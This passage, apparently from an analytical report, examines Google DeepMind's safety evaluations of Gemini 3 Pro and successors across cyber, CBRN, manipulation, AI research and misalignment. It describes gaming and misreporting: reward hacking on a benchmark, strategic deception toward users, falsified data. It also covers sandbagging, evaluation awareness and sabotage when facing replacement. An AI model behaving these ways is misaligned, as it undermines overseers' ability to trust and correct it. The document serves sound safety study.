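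Comparisons between models are less reliable. Google warns that Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts, longer step limits and better tools than earlier generations. The claim about attempts is only partly right. On the hard challenges, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had 50 attempts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200. With the same 2% chance per attempt, a model would have a 64% chance of credit after 50 attempts and an 87% chance after 100.

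Google also let Gemini 3 Pro take more than the 40 steps it allowed other models, and gave it a custom web search, a reader for long files and Python on Windows machines. The rise from 6 to 11 therefore reflects better tools and more steps as well as a better model. Google's choice makes sense, since a well-equipped attacker would have such tools, but it makes the rate of progress harder to measure.

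The older scores also changed. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges and had done better than Gemini 2.5 Pro across the benchmark. In November, it reported 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It had meanwhile raised the number of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 100, which may explain some or all of the difference.

#### Help for a human attacker

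The most serious problem with the cyber verdict is that the CCL is about help for attackers, while the harder test measures whether the model can carry out an attack alone. A skilled criminal could give the model the steps it does well and take over where it gets stuck. Similarly, Google wrote in the Deep Think card that its older suite of autonomous tests could not rule out the uplift CCL, because humans could get significant help with phases the suite did not cover.

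The score of 0 out of 13 also gives no credit for partial success, so a model that completed four stages of five would score the same as one that failed at the start. Google does not say how far Gemini 3 Pro got, but it called the results preliminary and hoped to publish more later. Outside testers found that the model was faster than humans at some individual steps, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering, but struggled with hard tasks. This supports Google's view that the model could not run a serious attack unaided, but it does not show how much money or time the model would save a professional.

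### Safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse

Google released Gemini 3 Pro with mitigations for both domains even though the model had reached neither CCL. Google DeepMind writes that these "may include" filters on users' queries, safety fine-tuning and processing of inputs, so readers cannot tell from this which ones were in place.

The rule for what the model should refuse is clearer. An answer breaks the rule if it gives concrete help with an attack, but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. In cybersecurity, the model may analyse known public exploits and discuss defensive coding. It may also answer general questions about offensive techniques if they name no specific target and the information is easy to find online.

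Google had described more of the system in the Deep Think card. Software flagged possible misuse, people including CBRN specialists examined the flagged cases, and Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders. Rate limits made it harder to extract information through many small requests. Google may have kept all of this for Gemini 3 Pro, but the FSF report does not describe it.

Google also does not publish any measure of how well the safeguards resist attack, although it claims that the cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed". The jailbreak results from Ma and colleagues and *aiXamine* give some reason for doubt, though neither was a dedicated test of these safeguards.

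Safeguards also do little if someone steals the model, because the thief can remove them. For all three misuse CCLs, the 2025 framework recommends security level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The 2026 version raises this to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

### Later CBRN and cyber verdicts

In February 2026, Google DeepMind reached the same formal conclusions for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro. The model was below the alert threshold for CBRN, and above the alert threshold but below the CCL for cyber. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN information as "accurate and occasionally actionable", but it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's, in Deep Think mode, as "highly accurate and actionable", though still too incomplete at critical stages to reach the CCL.

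Google also found that the model had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro, but gave no scores on either set of challenges. After accounting for the cost of the extra computation, Google found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think mode than without it.

By October 2026 both verdicts had reportedly changed, and Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs. The April 2026 framework defined both CCLs as the September 2025 version had, so a change of wording like the one after Deep Think is a less likely explanation.

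Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes far more space to safeguards than the Gemini 3 Pro report did. It has separate sections on how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, for both cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. It also covers monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and whether the model deliberately underperformed in CBRN tests. This makes sense because safeguards matter more when a developer can no longer rely on a model being unable to help cause these harms.

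### Manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and regards the critical capability level (CCL) for this risk as exploratory. A model reaches the CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind measured how often the model attempts to manipulate people and whether those attempts work. To measure frequency, Google had another chatbot play a user who had to make a decision, and counted the manipulative cues in the model's replies. It also checked for these cues in conversations from its study of human participants. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when Google told it to persuade the user and offered it manipulative techniques, and when Google simply asked it to help the user decide.

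The increase in manipulative cues during ordinary conversations is the more troubling result, because nobody had asked the model to manipulate. Google does not publish the rates, however. It gave the finding little weight in its verdict because the critical capability level (CCL) concerns the effect of manipulation, and Google saw no sign that the extra cues made the model more effective.

Google tested effectiveness on 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured their opinions before and after, and checked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The chatbots had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and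 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That last result is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Google does not make clear whether there were 421 participants per model or 421 across both. If 421 was the total, split equally, each model had about 210, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be almost ten percentage points for an outcome near 50%. A modest increase in persuasiveness could easily go unnoticed.

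The study also involved lower stakes than the situations the CCL describes, since it measured petition signing, and one conversation cannot show the effect of repeated contact. Comparing the chatbot with a human persuader would have been a harder test than comparing it with flashcards, which cannot answer objections.

Google DeepMind did not publish a number until February 2026, when it reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, relative to the non-AI baseline, for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. An odds ratio of 3.6 means that the share of people who changed their minds rose by a factor of less than 3.6. If 5% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, the figure for the AI group would be 16%, and if 30% did, it would be 61%.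 Google does not give the baseline percentage needed to calculate the actual increase. The figure is also the highest among several measures, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

An outside group tested Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. By contrast, Kowal and colleagues found that the model almost always complied when they asked it to argue for terrorism and other serious harms. Both results may be right, since the rate depends heavily on what the prompts ask for. Google does not publish the outside group's prompts or its exact rate.

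Google removed the phrase "did not near" the alert thresholds from the model card, but the FSF report's detailed results still contain it.

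## Tests of AI research ability and misalignment, and the outside testers

The remaining two domains in the FSF report are machine learning research and misalignment. They overlap because a model that does much of the research on its successors would have many chances to sabotage that work.

### AI research

Google DeepMind sees four main dangers in a model that is very good at AI research. Such a model could help malicious actors build dangerous systems, make developers depend on an assistant they cannot trust, concentrate economic or geopolitical power, or speed up progress until institutions cannot keep up. Google had no historical data on such events, so it set the CCLs by overall judgement rather than trying to estimate the expected harm.

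A model reaches the automation CCL if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration CCL if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

The acceleration CCL describes something that has already happened, so no test before release can show directly whether a model will reach it. Google instead inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's automation result, which was below the alert threshold, that the model could not yet speed up progress substantially. This is a weak inference, since a tool that cannot replace a research team may still make the team much faster. Data on how Google's own researchers worked with the model would have been better evidence, but the FSF report has none. By October 2026 Google was assessing acceleration separately, and in the *Gemini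 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work.

#### How RE-Bench works

Both verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro depend on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each takes a human engineer several hours. Google left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five.

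To get a stable score, Google ran 24 attempts per task, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them and took the best result in each sample. It used the average for the Scaling Law Experiment, because the model cannot see its score in that task and so could not pick out its best attempt. Google then scaled all the scores against a human-written solution, so that a score of 1 means the model did as well as the human.

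Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry, where the aim is to make a training script run faster. It did about as well as those models on the other three tasks. Google wrote that the aggregate score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, but did not give the score or the threshold.

Google DeepMind published the average three months later in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, reporting 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the alert threshold, so the threshold is above 1.27 unless Google changed it between the two assessments.

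#### Why a score above 1 is not automation

There are several reasons to doubt that an average of 1.04 means the model could already replace a researcher. One is that a very high score on one task can make up for low scores on others. Mowshowitz read Google's chart as showing that Gemini 3 Pro beat the human result on only two of the five tasks, in one case by a lot. One task also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average considerably. The model cut the running time of the Optimize LLM Foundry script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.

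Taking the best of 16 attempts also raises the score, as repeated attempts did in the cyberattack tests. The best attempt is a fair measure when a program can score every one, but in much of research no program can, so someone has to judge which of the 16 results is any good. Mowshowitz noted that the model had two hours to match what a person did in eight, but that counts only one of the 16 attempts. Google also found a transcript in which the model, nearly out of time, requested one more scoring run in case the result was lucky. Google labelled this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task better.

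Finally, the tasks are short and chosen by someone else. The automation CCL covers all of a research team's work, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Google also gives no cost figures, although the CCL's definition includes cost.

These points support the verdict on automation more than the verdict on acceleration. On acceleration, Google argued that a model is unlikely to speed up progress "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low", but a score on par with the human solution's is hard to call low. Mowshowitz, who considers this the most important domain, still accepted the conclusion and did not think the model was especially close to causing trouble.

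### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's misalignment tests come from *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025). The paper is about scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an aim that its developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. The first is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about the setting in which it is running. The second is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at about the level of the top 5% of people. They conclude that a model that fails tests of these abilities is very unlikely to scheme successfully, whatever its aims, and they call this argument a scheming inability safety case.

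The situational awareness tests check whether a model notices things about its own set-up that affect a task. In the stealth tests, Google gives the model an objective to pursue secretly and checks whether the model can achieve it without raising suspicion.

Google set two CCLs for these abilities. A model reaches the first if it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the second if Google cannot rule this out even when monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

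Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, with 50 attempts at each. Google ran these tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final one to perform about the same. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model did notably better on two situational awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. The original paper had five stealth challenges. In the FSF report, Google says in one place that it used five and in another that it used four, but does not explain the difference.

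#### What the tests leave out

Mowshowitz objected that stealth and situational awareness make a misaligned model more dangerous but are not themselves misalignment, since a model can have both and be harmless. He also disputed the claim that a model needs them to cause a catastrophe, because he would not expect a severely misaligned and highly capable model to turn out well just because it was bad at hiding.

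His first point is clearly right, and Google would probably accept it, since Google presents the tests as a way to assess risk, not to measure the model's aims. The second is a real disagreement. People have a good chance of noticing and stopping a model that can't hide what it is doing, but only if they are watching and have time to act. Phuong and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for a model that staff supervise closely than for one that runs thousands of tasks on its own.

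Google calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and expects it to change substantially. It set explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept in the other four domains, but not for misalignment. It described the AI research tests as the more mature way to manage misalignment risk.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantive new concerns that affected the safety case's scope and how far one could rely on it for decisions.

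The situational awareness half of the argument was weaker by February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others and no better at stealth, so Google again found it below the alert threshold. If this continues, the safety case will depend mostly on a few stealth tests.

Google later tested its models' tendencies as well as their abilities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by Google researchers, describes simulated tasks in which a model working as an agent had opportunities for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the test used stronger provocation. The Gemini 3 models wrote noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than the Gemini 2.5 models.

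Much of the misbehaviour seems to have come from role-play and overeagerness to finish the task. In one scenario, the model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. The sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2% when the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. The researchers concluded that current Gemini models did not appear "coherently misaligned", but that the models' overeagerness was a real risk when they worked unsupervised. The Argon report of October 2026 includes an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach, so Google's safety reports now address at least part of Mowshowitz's first objection.

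### Whether the model's reasoning can be trusted

Before Gemini 3 Pro answers, it writes out its reasoning in a trace, also called a chain of thought. Google treats these traces as central to its plan for handling misalignment, because staff or software can read them and look for signs of harmful intent. This works only if the traces stay readable and reflect how the model reached its answer.

An automated readability assessment, using measures from Emmons and colleagues, rated 99.98% of reasoning traces comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output, with no drop from the previous generation. Google does not give the number of traces or the tasks they came from. It printed one full trace as a representative example, but the question, how many of five animals swim better than they fly, is too easy to show much about the model's reasoning on hard problems.

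If a developer rewards reasoning that looks safe, the model may learn to write safe-looking reasoning traces while something else determines its answer. Google first trained Gemini 3 Pro on traces that other reasoning models had written. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and penalised long traces to make the reasoning efficient. It calculated the other rewards without looking at the traces, "with some minor exceptions" that it does not describe. Google believes that this training put no significant pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

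This is a sensible precaution, and Google's disclosure of it is useful. But neither measure tests whether a trace is faithful, as Mowshowitz pointed out. A trace can be clear and relevant to the answer but still leave out what decided it. For example, a model might agree with a user because the user seems to want agreement, then write a readable argument for the user's view. The penalty on length could also lead the model to leave out steps, though Google reports no sign of this.

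Google's conclusion is narrower than the two percentages might suggest. It believes the traces are accurate "for tasks where reasoning is necessary". The argument is that the model has to write down its intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, so the trace can't easily be irrelevant to how it got the answer. This doesn't apply to easier problems, which the model could solve without the trace.

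### Signs that the model recognised tests

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. It could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, to keep its developer from classifying it as dangerous. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain, and staff also read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests.

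They found no sandbagging, but found "a number of transcripts" in which Gemini 3 Pro was clearly aware that it was a language model in an artificial environment. In one, it wrote that a task was "likely a test". In another, it reasoned that a faulty calculator might be a deliberate part of the exercise. It also noticed an email with an impossible timestamp, attributed this to the simulation and carried on without mentioning it. In one trace from a stealth test, the model considered whether to "sandbag" and rejected the option because its instructions told it to achieve its goal.

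Google also searched outputs from the later stages of training and found at least one case where the model suspected that a long conversation was a memory test. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration. One trace included "My trust in reality is fading" and a table-flipping emoticon. These passages drew attention online, but Google's practical concern is that a model that recognises oversight during training may be more likely to learn to sandbag.

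Google gives no rate for any of this. Its staff could find only awareness that the model put into words, so their finding of no sandbagging is only as reliable as the traces. In a discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers said that other methods would probably give higher figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows a model a test transcript and a real one and asks which is which. The researcher regarded the result as an upper bound, because a test is easier to spot next to a real task than on its own.

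That study also found that awareness of being tested usually made Gemini behave more safely, which would make test results look better than its behaviour in real use. Sometimes the awareness made Gemini behave less safely, because it treated the scenario as a test of its ability to deceive and tried to pass.

### The deception finding

Outside testers ran two sets of tests related to misalignment. One measured whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research if Google used it internally. The testers found that it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged it unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way on its own, and Google's experts agreed.

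The other set measured what the model tended to do when it could gain an advantage through deception, scheming or sabotage. In some tests, it had a chance to deceive a user or developer about what it had done. The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google does not say what the circumstances were or how often the model deceived. Some scenarios also tested whether the model would sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it, but Google does not report those results separately.

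Google replied that the deception could affect "user experience" in rare situations when people use the model as an agent, but that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. Its stated reason for not treating the most worrying outside result as a severe risk therefore depends heavily on the 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 results, which came from tests that Google had called exploratory and set no risk criteria for.

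Mowshowitz agreed with Google that the model did not pose a catastrophic risk, but for a different reason. He also thought that even rare and clumsy deception could do users a lot of practical harm. The term "user experience" understates this harm, because someone who asks an agent to run software tests needs to know whether it really ran them.

### Who the outside testers were

The FSF report names no outside testers. It refers to them as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one group or several worked on a given domain. Google says the groups independently tested a similar earlier version of the model, using methods they chose themselves. But Google wrote the summaries of their findings, and it describes the results as consistent with its own in CBRN, cybersecurity and AI research sabotage.

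In the launch post, Pichai and the heads of Google DeepMind wrote that they had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more". Three weeks later, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three companies as testers of models including Gemini 3, and added that AISI had tested Google's most capable models since November 2023. Neither post specifies what each organisation tested.

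Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming, probably ran the deception tests. In the same months, it tested OpenAI's models for strategic deception and sabotage, and it judged GPT-5.2 "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming", which is close to the wording in the FSF report. However, AISI could have run the deception tests instead, since it also tests whether models sabotage research.

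Google had disclosed less about outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the first version of that model's card did not mention outside testing, and an update on 28 April 2025 added "third party external testers" without naming them. Google and other companies had promised to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in their risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google would not say whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to US or UK government evaluators. The Gemini 3 Pro documents come closer to meeting the promise, since they summarise outside findings by domain and some of the testers are named elsewhere.

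#### Reporting by OpenAI and Anthropic

Other developers were more open in the same months. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the scope and main findings of its assessments for the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but has no entry for a Google model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives a fuller account of one of these assessments, with examples of deception such as submitting false measurements to auditors.

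Anthropic (2025) went further in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4. It asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the report and published the review with it, although it redacted some of the text.

| Model | Date of assessment or report | Outside tester or reviewer | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness |
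| Claude Opus 4 | 26 October 2025 | METR | METR's own review |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | Apollo Research | Sometimes falsifies data or denies past actions, but probably can't cause a catastrophe by scheming |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not named in the FSF report | Substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Apollo Research | Similar to other recent leading models |

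Gemini 3 Pro's result is not obviously worse than the others in the table. Apollo also found deception in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in an assessment dated the day Gemini 3 Pro launched. But readers can find out who tested OpenAI's model and what kinds of deception they saw, which they can't do for Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic also disclosed more about how testers worked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that AISI received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025 and examined it for misalignment threats such as self-preservation. AISI then changed key features of the test environments to check its results. UK AISI has since published its own account of sabotage tests on several named Claude models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems.

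Naming a tester does not guarantee a useful result. In February 2026, for example, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But readers could not have learned this from a report that referred only to "third party evaluator(s)".

Google gave outside testing more space in the Argon report, which has a general section on independent external testing, another on work with other third parties, and separate sections on outside tests for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.
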